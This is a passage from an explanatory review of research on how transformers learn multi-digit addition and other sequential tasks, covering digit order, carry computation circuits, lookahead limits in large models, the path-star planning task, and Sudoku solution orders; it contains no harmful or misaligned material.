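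*Number Cookbook* had less success with a later model, Llama-3.1-8B. Ordinary fine-tuning improved its arithmetic considerably, but changing the number format, the tokenizer or the encoding of positions during fine-tuning disrupted what the model had already learned. None of the modified versions beat ordinary fine-tuning. Reversal is therefore mainly a tool for studying how networks learn, and models trained on ordinary text have to handle numbers written with the leading digit first.

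### Sums of four numbers

In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with almost the same network and got the opposite result, with the plain format converging faster. Their models added four numbers between 0 and 999, as in 349+102+382+907=1740, and trained on a million examples.

They also tracked the error rate of each digit during training. The models learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units. One would expect the opposite order, since the units digit needs no carry. The pattern was the same in the reverse format, where the model writes the units digit first. It also appeared with two scrambled output orders, reversed operands, other random starting points and networks of 20 million and 100 million parameters. Pythia-1B, a model already trained on ordinary text, showed the same pattern when Zhao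 and colleagues fine-tuned it on plain sums.

Some variants departed from this pattern. A network that could attend in both directions over the text so far also began with the higher digits, but later got better at the units than at the tens. With two other common position encodings, the models learned the top three digits in the usual order but still hadn't learned the units digit after more than two million training steps.

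The reverse model's answers were already close to the correct sum while their lower digits were still wrong. Early in training, its errors ranged over hundreds. By about 10,000 steps most were within 100, and by about 60,000 most were within 20. In effect, the model was estimating the sum with growing precision, although it wrote the least significant digit first.

### Why the leading digit is easiest to learn

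Zhao and colleagues explain the order with mutual information, the average number of bits of information that one quantity provides about another. Four random numbers below 1,000 add up to about 2,000 on average. If one of them is in the 900s, the average rises to about 2,450, and if it is below 100, the average falls to about 1,550. A single hundreds digit is therefore correlated with the thousands digit of the answer, and a network can start to lower its loss by learning this correlation.

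By contrast, a network can predict the units digit no better than chance until it correctly combines all four of the units digits being added. The fourth can be any digit, so knowing the other three leaves all ten results equally likely. Zhao and colleagues prove that the mutual information between any one operand digit and any lower digit of the answer is zero.

Each operand digit has positive mutual information with the answer digit in its column once the carry out of that column is known. For example, if the units column carries nothing, its digits add to 9 or less, so an operand ending in 9 means the answer also ends in 9. Zhao and colleagues propose that a model first learns the correlation in the top digit, begins to represent carries to predict that digit better, and can then use the carries to learn the lower digits.

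In the reverse format, the thousands digit appears last, so this help has to come through the parameters, which the network shares across all positions, rather than through the text. Each sharp drop in training loss came when the mutual information in the model's predictions for one more digit rose to match that in the data, which fits this account. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the measurements don't show directly that the network represents carries.

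Their ablations are stronger evidence. They replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3 and left the rest of the answer correct. In the reverse format, the model writes the other three digits before the corrupted one, so the corruption did not make them harder to predict from the preceding text. Yet the error rates on those three digits stayed near 90%, the rate expected from guessing, for hundreds of thousands of steps.

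Random targets might have disturbed training in some general way, so Zhao and colleagues also kept the answers correct and stopped scoring the thousands digit. The other three digits again stayed near 90% error through 800,000 steps. When they left the hundreds digit unscored instead, the model failed to learn the tens and units.

This result fits poorly with the lemmas of Lee and colleagues. Predicting the units digit first is the simplest step in the procedure, since it requires four digits and no carry, but the network failed to learn it when the top digit gave no training signal. The number of inputs a function needs is evidently a poor predictor of how easily gradient descent finds it.

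However, the model doesn't strictly need to learn one digit before it can learn the next. Randomising the tens digit in the reverse format didn't stop it from learning the units. In the plain format, randomising the hundreds digit only delayed learning. The model took about 125,000 steps instead of 25,000 to learn the tens, and about 200,000 instead of 40,000 to learn the units.

Multiplication also tests this account. Zhao and colleagues trained models to multiply numbers of up to 40 digits by a single digit, and the models learned the product from both ends at once. Accuracy spread from the leading digit to lower digits, while the models learned the units digit early and independently. Mutual information predicts this, because the last digit of a product, unlike that of a sum, correlates with the last digit of a single factor. For example, an even factor always gives an even product. For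 37 × 24, rounding gives the leading digit and multiplying the last digits gives the units digit, so the models seem to have started with the digits that shortcuts can supply.

Scratchpads sped up learning to add but did not fully restore the schoolbook order. A model that first regrouped the operands into hundreds, tens and units needed about 10,000 training steps, while the standard model needed about 60,000, and it still learned the leading digits first. A model that also wrote out the total for each group needed only about 1,000 steps, and learned the thousands digit first and the other three almost together.

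### Can both results be right?

The two studies used nearly identical networks but differed in much else.

| | Lee and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in each sum | 2 | 4 |
| Training examples | 10,000 in the main comparison | 1,000,000 |
| Choice of examples | Balanced by length and carries | Uniformly random |
| Layout | Many examples in each training sequence | One example in each, padded to a fixed length |
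| Main measure | Accuracy for a given number of examples | Error of each digit over training time |

The studies probably don't conflict over the order in which a model learns the digits. Zhao and colleagues also ran two-number sums, and the model still learned the leading digits first. *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (2024) reports the same order for two-number addition. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) also reports it for reversed sums of two numbers of up to four digits, where the model learned to predict the final carry correctly before it learned the rest of the answer. A model trained on reversed digits can learn its last digit first and still finish learning addition sooner than a model trained on digits in the usual order.

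The real disagreement is over which format models learn faster, and the number of operands may well explain it. With two operands, a column has 100 combinations of digits and two possible incoming carries, or 200 cases. With four operands, it has 10,000 combinations and four possible carries, or 40,000 cases. The column rule that makes the reverse format attractive is therefore much harder to learn from examples. But a rough estimate of the total is hardly more difficult with four numbers than with two, and the plain format lets the model use that estimate to write the leading digits before it needs the others.

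The amount of data may matter as much. By a rough count, the models in both studies processed 20 to 30 million sums in training, but Lee and colleagues' model processed each of its 10,000 examples about 2,000 times, while Zhao and colleagues' model processed each of its million about 30 times. Reversal may help a model learn a general rule when examples are few, but not when they are plentiful. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, a plain model trained on 40,000 sums mixed with Shakespeare added almost perfectly when the prompt included a worked example.

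Deciding between these explanations would require training the same network on sums of two, three and four numbers, in both formats, with 10,000 and with a million examples. Every run would need the same delimiter, padding and sampling. If the number of operands is responsible, the reverse format should do better than the plain format with two numbers and worse with four, at both data sizes. If the amount of data is responsible, the plain format should match the reverse format on two-number sums once it has a million examples. Neither paper reports the full set of runs.

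Kim and No (2026), in *The Confidence Shortcut*, come close to isolating a different part of the problem, the order in which a model writes its answer after training. They used masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in blanks anywhere in a text and can therefore write the digits of a sum in any order. They trained a model with 350,000 parameters on 20,000 sums of 32-digit numbers. Then they had the same trained model answer either units digit first or starting with whichever digit it was most confident about.

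Both orders gave perfect accuracy on ordinary sums. They differed only when a carry had to pass through a long run of columns that each added to 9. With runs of at least 28 columns, writing the units first was still perfect, but writing by confidence got 4 of 500 sums wrong. Typically, the model wrote the digit just above the run too early. It treated the carry into that column as equal to the carry out, which it could compute from the column itself.

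LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model trained on 2.3 trillion tokens of text, made the same kind of mistake on 17 of 200 such sums when it wrote the digits in order of confidence, and on none when it wrote the units first. Confidence order is not the same as writing the leading digit first, and these networks differ from ordinary language models. But training was identical in each comparison, so the order of writing alone caused the errors. This agrees with the argument in *Number Cookbook* that order rarely matters for carries, and also shows that order has a large effect on the few sums where it does matter.

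### Sums longer than those in training

A model that had learned the column rule itself should be able to add numbers of any length, but Lee and colleagues' models couldn't. A reverse model trained on one-digit and three-digit sums failed at two-digit and four-digit ones, and a plain model trained on up to seven digits failed at eight. Even a model trained on detailed scratchpads for three-digit sums tended to drop a digit when given four-digit numbers.

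Later work got much further, nearly always by combining reversal with another technique. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) lists earlier results that went from 8 digits in training to 9 in testing, from 10 to 11, and from 40 to 100. The last combined reversed digits with randomised position encodings and index hints, which are letters that mark each digit's place, so that 42+39=81 becomes a4b2+a3b9=a8b1. *Arbitrary-Length Generalization for Addition in a Tiny Transformer* (Patriota, 2024) reports that another group trained on 20-digit numbers and reached about 99% accuracy on sums of up to 100 digits by encoding each digit's position within its number. Such successes can be fragile, as the title of *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) indicates.

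*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) reports an ordinary transformer that adds numbers of up to 100 digits without hints. The researchers reversed both the operands and the answers and trained the model on two million sums of 1 to 16 digits. They then had the model answer 50,000 sums that were one digit longer and added its answers to the training data. They repeated this one digit at a time, and accuracy remained nearly perfect up to 100 digits, although they supplied no more correct answers. Each round requires only a small extension of what the model can already do, because the model trains on each length before it has to master the next.

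Because these methods combine several changes, they don't show how much reversal contributes. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) tests this most directly. It gave models index hints in both the plain and reversed formats, so that matching the digits was no longer the problem, and tested them on 50-digit sums with carry chains longer than any in training. The models trained on the plain format never generalised to these sums. Most of those trained on the reversed format solved them perfectly once their training included sums of more than 40 digits.

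*Number Cookbook* found that reversing the digits was no better than zero-padding for extending to longer numbers, but its argument concerns random sums, which rarely contain long carry chains. On such sums, a plain model that looks a few columns ahead will nearly always be right, and the main difficulty is aligning the digits. When a carry chain is longer than any in training, the plain model has to look further ahead than it has learned to before it can write the first digit. The reverse model can follow the chain one column at a time, working out each carry from the digit it has just written.

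## How a network writes the leading digit before working out the carries

The sum 44,444 + 55,555 is 99,999, while 44,444 + 55,556 is 100,000. The questions differ only in their last digit, but the answers differ in every digit and in length. A network that writes in the plain format must start with either a 9 or a 1, so the units column has to affect the first digit it writes. Addition is a good case for studying silent derivation because researchers know exactly what a correct method has to compute, and they can inspect a small network to see whether it computes it.

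### How often a distant column matters

Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 add to 8 or less, 45 add to 10 or more, and 10 add to exactly 9. As *Number Cookbook* pointed out, whether a column carries depends on the columns to its right only when its digits add to 9.

In 44,444 + 55,556, the units add to 10 and the other four columns each add to 9, so a carry travels from the units to the front. This happens in about one random five-digit sum in 22,000 (0.45 × 0.1⁴). For ten-digit numbers, it happens about once in 2.2 billion sums.

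Suppose a network checks k columns below the digit it is writing. The carry stays undecided only if all k columns add to 9, which has a probability of 0.1ᵏ. With a calibrated guess, an undecided carry adds at most one bit of loss on average, so the average loss is at most 0.1ᵏ bits per carry. The actual loss is a little lower because a run of columns that add to 9 passes the same carry through every column, and during training the network sees the correct digit above the run, which reveals that carry.

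| Columns checked | Undecided carries, random digits | Undecided carries if half of all columns add to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 1% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 0.1% |

With random digits, checking the first column reduces average loss by about 0.9 bits per carry, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. The sixth reduces it by less than 0.00001 bits. A short lookahead therefore gives most of the reduction, and a full derivation adds very little unless the training data contain many long carry chains. In the last column of the table, which shows such a case, the sixth check still reduces loss by about 0.016 bits.

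This calculation describes the incentive but doesn't predict what a network will learn. A general method might be as easy to learn as a two-column one, in which case the network would handle long carry chains even though training gave it little reward for doing so.

### A one-layer network that checks two columns

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a transformer with a single layer to add five-digit numbers. It had three attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the text to another. They used 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible questions, so the network could not have memorised the answers. To write the thousands digit, it does the following:

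1. One head reads the tens column and reports whether it carries.
2. Another head reads the hundreds column and reports whether it carries, adds to exactly 9, or does neither.
3. The remaining head reads the thousands column and gives the last digit of its sum.
4. The rest of the layer turns these three results, which have 2 × 3 × 10 = 60 possible combinations, into the digit to write.

The network repeats this for each middle digit from left to right, computing each one just before writing it. It doesn't reuse intermediate results from one digit to compute the next.

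To test this account, Quirke and Barez replaced the output of one head at a time with its average over many sums, a technique called ablation. On sums without carries, removing the head that adds the current column raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while removing either of the others raised it only to 0.08. They also ablated whole positions and found that the network did all its useful computation from the equals sign onwards. They did not directly test their claim that the last step is a memorised table of 60 entries.

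The method should fail whenever a carry has to pass through two columns whose digits sum to 9, and it does. The network correctly adds 45 + 55 but has trouble with 445 + 555. Strictly applied, the method would give 099,000 for 44,444 + 55,556, because the carry would reach the hundreds column and go no further.

A rule that checks two columns and otherwise assumes no carry would get 1.35% of random five-digit sums wrong. In a later test of a million questions, a one-layer network of the same design got 1.26% wrong. This network approximates the carry, even though its training data contained extra carry chains.

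### Two-layer networks that derive the carry

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) ran the later test in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*. They first tried to fix the one-layer design. More hard examples made training faster but did not lower the final loss. Adding attention heads did not help, and neither did replacing the equals sign with the word "equals", which gave the network more positions to compute in. The smallest network that clearly did better had two layers of three heads each.

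They enriched 60% of the training data with difficult cases. For carry chains, they changed some digits of one number so that those columns added to 9. Random sampling would have produced almost none of the longest chains. Each training run used only 1 to 4 million sums, and even 4 million random ten-digit sums would have about a 0.2% chance of including one in which a carry travelled from the last digit to the first.

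| Digits in each number | Layers | Wrong answers per million |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 12,621 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 13 | 2 | 1 |
| 14 | 2 | 199 |
| 15 | 2 | 10 |

From the insides of the accurate networks, Quirke and colleagues worked out an exact method for adding from left to right:

1. Label each column 0 if it cannot carry, 1 if it must carry, and U (uncertain) if it adds to 9. The units column is never uncertain, because nothing carries into it.
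2. To find the carry out of a column, start with that column's label. If it is U, use the label of the column below, and continue down until a label is 0 or 1.
3. Add this carry to the digits of the column above and write the last digit of the result.

For 44,444 + 55,555 the labels are U, U, U, U, 0, so nothing carries and the answer starts with 9. For 44,444 + 55,556 they are U, U, U, U, 1, so the answer starts with 1.

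The network doesn't need a layer for every column in the chain because it can label several columns in parallel. It starts labeling some columns while it is still processing the second number, as soon as both digits of a column have appeared. The one-layer network didn't use those earlier positions.

Quirke and colleagues tested whether the networks use these carries by copying internal activations from one sum into another with a different deciding carry. This changed only the answer digit that depended on the carry, and copying activations from a sum with the same carry did not change that digit. They ran the full set of tests on four networks, two trained only on addition and two on both addition and subtraction.

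In another test, they kept only the 48 of a five-digit network's 152 components that their map marked as useful, and replaced the rest with averages. The network retained 94% of its accuracy, but it retained none when they kept 48 random components instead.

This is strong evidence that the networks derive the carry, at least for numbers of the length each was trained on. In the written method, every carry is settled by the time the equals sign appears, but Quirke and colleagues could read the settled carry only two or three tokens later, around the point where the network used it. They also did not identify any single head that picks out the deciding column. Because all the two-layer networks were trained on enriched data, the comparison shows that one layer was too few, but not how much of the success came from the data.

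Other small networks also compute carries explicitly. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) describes a head that adds the current column while collecting information about others, and compares the network to the circuit that adds binary digits in a computer. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) trained a network to multiply with a space before each digit of the product, where the network stored the incoming carry. The paper attributes the different behaviour of large pretrained models to data that "never forced a systematic carry". This explanation agrees with the loss calculation, but the multiplication experiment doesn't test it on a large model.

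### One-digit lookahead in large models

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, studied three pretrained models, Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B. They propose that when such models write a digit of a sum, they use only the next column to the right to predict the carry, and guess if that column doesn't settle it.

Their first evidence came from probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a quantity from a network's internal activations. Mistral and Gemma write one digit per token. As they wrote the hundreds digit of sums like 147 + 255, a probe could read the tens digit of the answer much more accurately than the units digit, which it got right less than 24% of the time (chance is 10%). This doesn't rule out that the networks look ahead to the units column, because the hundreds digit depends on whether that column carries, not on which digit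 it produces.

Comparing selected sums tests the proposal more directly. In 252 + 163 = 415, the tens column carries whatever the units are, and the models usually wrote the first digit correctly. They made many more mistakes on sums like 246 + 155 = 401 and 256 + 142 = 398, where the tens digits add to 9 and the first digit therefore depends on whether the units carry.

Llama-3 writes three digits per token, so it has to work out all three at once. Baeumel and colleagues tested whether it could carry from the second token into the first when adding six-digit numbers. It could when the hundreds digits produced the carry themselves, but its accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply in sums like 111,382 + 111,634, where the carry starts in the tens and passes through the hundreds because the digits there add up to 9.

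The overall accuracies fit less well. Baeumel and colleagues calculated that one-digit lookahead would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time with two numbers and 87.8% with four. But they treated every possible column total as equally likely, when two random digits add up to 9 ten times as often as to 0 or 18. With random digits, looking one column to the right and guessing when the carry is still uncertain gives about 95% with two numbers and 85% with four.

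On two-number sums, Gemma scored 97.1% without a worked example in the prompt and 98.0% with one. Mistral scored 94.6% and 97.5%. Even if all of Gemma's errors fell on the 10% of sums where the tens digits add to 9, it got between 70% and 80% of those right. A model that didn't use the units digits could get only about 55% of them right, so Gemma probably uses some information from the units.

The models do worse on sums of four numbers than one-digit lookahead allows. The carry out of the units column is 1 or 2 about 91% of the time in these sums, so a model that looked only one column ahead and made the most likely guess would get about 95% of first digits right. Measured accuracy instead fell along the coin-toss curve as the number of addends grew, and dropped below it for sums of eight to eleven numbers. One-digit lookahead predicts which sums are hard, but it doesn't fully explain what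 the models compute.

### A noisy estimate of the carry

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain similar mistakes differently. They had Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model, add three ten-digit numbers with no written steps. It got 28% of the sums completely right. At the position they studied most closely, 93% of its wrong digits were off by exactly one.

They propose that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add to 14 and the units to 11. Measured in hundreds, these columns contribute 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the true carry, 1. If the model's internal estimate contains random noise, it will make mistakes mainly when the true value is close to a whole number. Let δ be the part after the decimal point and σ the typical size of the noise. Then

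P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(x) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity exceeds its mean by more than x standard deviations.

The observed errors did cluster near whole numbers, and the best fit gave a σ of about 0.05. With that much noise, the error rate is 50% at a whole number, 16% at a distance of 0.05, and 2% at a distance of 0.1. The estimate was worse for sums of more numbers, and σ rose to 0.12 for four numbers and 0.25 for five.

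Wen and colleagues then found the direction in the model's activations that separated sums with a carry of 1 from similar sums with a carry of 2, and pushed individual activations along it. This changed the digit the model wrote. Activations further from the boundary between the two groups needed a larger push.

They also used probes to decode the column sum and the carry separately, then recombined them into an answer digit with 86.7% accuracy. Replacing the decoded carry with the true one raised accuracy to 96.0%, while replacing the decoded column sum raised it only to 90.5%, so the decoded carry caused more of the errors. Qwen3-4B approximates the carry, and with noise of 0.05 it could not distinguish the two sums at the start of this section, whose values are 0.99999 and 1.

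A model that makes a noisy estimate of the sum can also appear to look ahead only one digit. The next column down contributes tenths to the estimate and the one below it contributes hundredths, which the noise mostly hides. With noise of σ = 0.05, a model adding two numbers would get the carry right about 73% of the time when the next column added to 9. This is better than guessing without the lower columns and close to what Gemma's scores suggest, although the noise figure comes from a different model and task.

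The estimate may be a stage in learning an exact method. Wen and colleagues examined two of the small addition networks that Quirke's group had trained. The partly trained network made errors near whole numbers, as Qwen3-4B did, and its internal states for neighbouring digits overlapped. In the fully trained network, the states formed more clearly separated clusters. Zhao and colleagues' small models also began with a rough estimate of the sum and refined it during training. A general-purpose model may stop at the estimate because further precision would hardly lower its loss.

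### Other evidence from large models

According to *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), there is still no unified account of how language models do arithmetic, and the findings do differ. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate circuits for each digit position, and its interventions confirmed that these circuits affect the answer. *All for One* (2025) reports one general circuit that handles sums of two or three numbers, whether the prompt uses symbols ("3 + 4 + 5") or words ("The sum of 3 and 4 is"). It contrasts this circuit with the collection of heuristics found in earlier work, each useful for a limited range of inputs.

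In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers. According to Quirke and colleagues' summary of the result, the model combines lookup tables with an estimate of the sum's size, rather than using a single method that works for any number of digits.

*Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) traced addition through the layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Probes could first decode the form of the question, then the quantities needed for the calculation, then the digits of the result. The correct token became the model's top choice only near the last layers. This suggests that the model computes the answer rather than recalling it. However, a probe can find information that the network doesn't use, and the sequence is as consistent with an estimate as with an exact derivation.

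Larger models also make mistakes at the boundary. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits and write just the answer. Two common errors were carrying from a column whose total, including any incoming carry, was 9, and failing to carry from one whose total was 10. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were of these kinds, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more often misaligned the digits. Some of these 2025 models can reason in text that the user doesn't see, so the errors may not all come from immediate answers.

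Bie and colleagues also selected sums with exactly 15 such borderline columns, usually about 75 digits long. For several models, the position of the first mistake was close to what we would expect if every borderline column carried the same independent risk of error. At a 2% risk per column, for example, a model would get all 15 right about 74% of the time.

Borderline columns could help distinguish lookahead from estimation. A column can total 10 from 5 + 5 with no incoming carry, or from 4 + 5 with one. A model that checked one column exactly would never miss the carry from 5 + 5, because that column carries whatever the lower digits are, whereas a model making a noisy estimate could miss the carry in either case. Bie and colleagues count the two cases together, so separating them would be a simple test of what the larger models do.

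## Answer orders that stop a model from learning: paths, puzzles and products

Small networks learn to add in the plain format partly because looking a short way ahead is enough to determine most carries, so even a partly correct method improves their predictions. In some other tasks, the first token of the answer depends on a chain of steps, and getting most of the steps right is no better than guessing. A network may never learn to predict that token, even if it has enough layers to carry out the whole chain.

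### A path with one hard choice

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a task of this kind for *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*. Several paths lead outward from a start node, like the arms of a star, and never meet. The model reads a list of connections in random order, followed by the start node and the goal, which is the end of one path. It then has to write the path from start to goal.

Suppose the start is 12 and the two paths are 12, 40, 7, 33 and 12, 25, 61, 18. The list might be

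7→33, 12→25, 61→18, 12→40, 25→61, 40→7

If the goal is 33, the answer is 12, 40, 7, 33. The only hard part is the 40, because the start, 12, connects to both 40 and 25. The easiest way to choose is to work backward from 33 to 7, and then from 7 to 40. The answer is therefore a small conclusion-first text, because the choice of 40 comes before the nodes that justify it.

Training always supplies the correct earlier tokens (teacher forcing), which creates a shortcut for every node after the 40. To predict the 7, the model can ignore the goal and only has to find the connection that begins with 40. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

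Once a model has learned the shortcut, it has almost no loss on the later nodes, so they no longer affect training. The model might otherwise have learned from them to trace paths. The only remaining signal comes from the first choice, which requires the whole backward chain. With ten candidate operations for each of four steps, a network would have 10,000 combinations to search, and a combination with three correct steps would predict no better than a guess. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that a network inclined to repeat the same operation at every step would have only ten candidates to try. Every step in their task is the same, so the argument doesn't prove that the task is unlearnable.

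In practice, the models failed completely. The table shows results for GPT-2 Large, a 36-layer model from 2019, which Bachmann and Nagarajan fine-tuned on 200,000 graphs of each shape. Each path's node count includes the start node.

| Graph | Guessing | Usual order | Path reversed | Earlier nodes hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of 5 nodes | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 paths of 20 nodes | 50% | 49.2% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
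| 5 paths of 5 nodes | 20% | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 paths of 5 nodes | 10% | 10.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 paths of 5 nodes | 5% | 3.5% | 99.9% | 0.0% |

In the usual order, the model picked a path at random. A smaller transformer and Mamba, a different type of network, did no better. On most graph shapes, the models got every training example right but still guessed on test graphs of the same shape, so they must have memorised the first choices in the training examples.

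When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the models a random neighbour of the start as the first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, even if it led away from the goal, as they would if they had learned the shortcut. Reversing the path removes the hard choice, because only one connection leads into each node.

The model fails to learn to derive the first choice even though doing so would remove nearly all the loss on the answer. With two paths, guessing that choice adds 1 bit of loss, while the shortcut lets the model predict the other nodes with almost none. But no small change towards the derivation seems to lower the loss, so gradient descent doesn't move the model towards it.

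### Hiding the correct earlier tokens

The last column of the table shows the results after Bachmann and Nagarajan removed the shortcut by replacing the earlier nodes of the answer with identical dummy tokens, in both training and testing. The model then had to predict every node from the graph alone.

GPT-2 Large then solved several of the graphs almost perfectly. It learned the nodes nearest the goal first, presumably because finding the node just before the goal takes only one lookup, and the network can use each node it finds to find the one before it. The model had to work out the rest of the path internally before it could write the first choice. It was therefore capable of the silent derivation, but the usual training had failed to produce it.

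The method often failed too. On the graphs with 0% accuracy, the model couldn't even fit its training examples. Of the networks trained from scratch, only the transformer succeeded, and only on the smallest graph.

Hiding the earlier digits also helped in Bachmann and Nagarajan's three-digit addition test, though slightly less than reversing the answer. They suggest that the plain format contains a milder shortcut, because the leading digits of a sum give some information about the later ones. For example, when two single digits add to ten or more, the units digit of the sum is 0 a fifth of the time and never 9. A model that relies on such hints is under less pressure to learn the addition itself, but in this test the hints seem only to have slowed learning.

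Training models to predict several future tokens at once solves the star task, according to *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026). The paper also tests a branching graph on which the shortcut doesn't work. There, models trained on ordinary next-token prediction begin to learn to plan, though less well. However, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) compares several methods for predicting further ahead and reports that they made models noticeably worse at predicting the next token.

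### When path-finding becomes learnable

The shortcut does harm because the model loses the help that later nodes could have given it in learning the first choice. That choice is just as hard without the shortcut. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first node after the start, its accuracy stayed at the level of guessing. Frydenlund (2024) found the same in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*.

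Frydenlund repeated the original experiment 11 times for each number of paths, and every run failed. With two to five paths, every run succeeded once the goal came before the list and the list kept each path's connections together and in order. But in that layout the correct first node is always the same distance before the goal in the list. A model can copy it without tracing the path, as Frydenlund later pointed out, so this success is weak evidence that the models learned to search.

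The follow-up is more informative. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, generated new graphs throughout training, so that models could not memorise them. Small transformers still failed on graphs of only nine nodes. They could learn small graphs after any one of several changes to the training data:

- hiding or replacing some of the correct earlier nodes at random
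- choosing the goal from anywhere along the path, instead of always using the end
- mixing paths of different lengths
- training on branching trees and testing on stars

Frydenlund's explanation is that each change gives the model easier versions of the same problem. If the goal is two steps from the start, a single backward step finds the first node. A network that has learned this step has less left to learn when the goal is three steps away. Moving the goal or varying the lengths does not remove the shortcut, so a model can learn both the shortcut and the search.

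Another of Frydenlund's experiments let models list the nodes of the correct path in any order before writing the path itself. Listing them backward from the goal would have made the task trivial, but the models learned to do this only when the training data included examples of it.

None of these changes kept working as the paths became longer or more numerous. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) reports the same limit with more varied graphs. When the network's size was fixed, the chance that a training run succeeded fell almost to zero as the graphs grew, and larger networks did not change the trend.

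The failure also seems limited to graphs given in the prompt. If a model instead memorises one large star graph during training, next-token prediction teaches it the first step, even with 50,000 nodes, according to *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025).

Researchers disagree about what this means for ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture, but did not test, that a model trained on stories would learn to predict each resolution from the events before it and never learn to plan the resolution before writing the conflict. Frydenlund replies that a failure that disappears after minor changes to the task is unlikely to be as severe in complex tasks. Ordinary text contains easy and hard versions of many problems, as a textbook chapter does, so Frydenlund's argument is convincing for short derivations. It is less convincing for long ones, because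 easier examples stopped helping as the graphs grew.

### Sudoku in three orders

A completed Sudoku grid is the same whatever order its cells are filled in, but some cells are much easier to work out than others. In *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 42 million parameters on 1.8 million puzzles. For each empty cell, the model wrote the row, the column and the value. The researchers varied only the order of the cells in the training solutions.

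| Order of cells in training | Cells correct | Whole puzzles correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random | about 52% | about 1% |
| Top left to bottom right | 58.64% | 7.2% |
| Order in which a solver filled them | 94.23% | 87.18% |

The solver program applied seven strategies people use, starting with the easiest, and filled in each cell once it had determined the value. In the fixed order, the model has to begin with the first empty cell in the top row. That cell may depend on a dozen others that the model hasn't written yet.

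Choosing cells for the model at test time did not make up for a bad order in training. When Shah and colleagues had the solver choose each cell, so that the model only had to supply the value, the accuracy of the model trained in random order rose by about 3 percentage points, to 54.57%. The same help raised the accuracy of the model trained in the solver's order to 99.02%, so most of the mistakes that model made without help came from choosing cells it could not yet solve. Keeping the five most probable partial solutions at each step, instead of one, raised its score on whole puzzles to 94.21%.

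With the solver's order, the model still has to derive some steps silently. Only two of the seven strategies fill in a value. The other five rule values out, and these eliminations never appear in the training text. Shah and colleagues used probes on the network and found that it tracked the possible values for each cell, much as the solver did. A model can evidently learn unwritten steps when only a few come between one written result and the next.

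### Finding a learnable order automatically

The Sudoku solver and the reversed digits both depended on someone knowing how to do the task. In *Discovering Learning-Friendly Generation Orders for Sequential Computation*, Sato, Kawamoto and Kera (2025) looked for good orders without that knowledge.

The first experiments used six tasks in which each output depends on the one before it. In one, the model keeps a running total that resets to zero whenever it would go negative, so the inputs 3, −5, 4, 2 give the outputs 3, 0, 4, 6. If the model writes the outputs from first to last, each one takes a single addition. If it starts with the 6, it has to work through the whole chain first. With 20 numbers, models trained to write the outputs from first to last got between 99.6% and 100% of sequences completely right, depending on the task, compared with between 0.1% and 9.4% for models trained to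 write them from last to first.

To find a good order, Sato and colleagues trained a small transformer briefly on a mixture of up to 10,080 orders and checked which had the lowest loss. They rearranged large blocks of the best candidates, then smaller pieces within those blocks, and repeated the test. For the running total, the search found the correct order of 13 numbers among more than six billion possibilities.

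The search also rediscovered the reverse format for multiplication. With numbers of up to five digits, the discovered order gave 100% accuracy on the harder products, compared with 72.9% for leading digit first. With numbers of up to ten digits, it gave 98.2%, compared with 9.7%, but the search needed a more structured set of starting orders because it had already failed at six digits with random ones.

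An order can be bad even if every result comes after the values it depends on. Sato and colleagues simulated systems of four interacting variables and compared four orders that all met this condition. On one system, two of the orders gave 100% accuracy and the other two gave 0%.

They caution that natural language is different, because common word patterns let a model do moderately well in almost any order. One study of proofs fits this. In *Next-Token Prediction Task Assumes Optimal Data Ordering for LLM Training*, An, Imani and colleagues (2024) point out that people arrange proofs so that readers can check them, which may not be an order in which anyone could have discovered the steps. They trained models on logic proofs with the steps in different orders, and the best order improved the success rate by 11 percent over the worst, a much smaller effect than the collapse in the artificial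 tasks.

### Why bare products fail to teach multiplication

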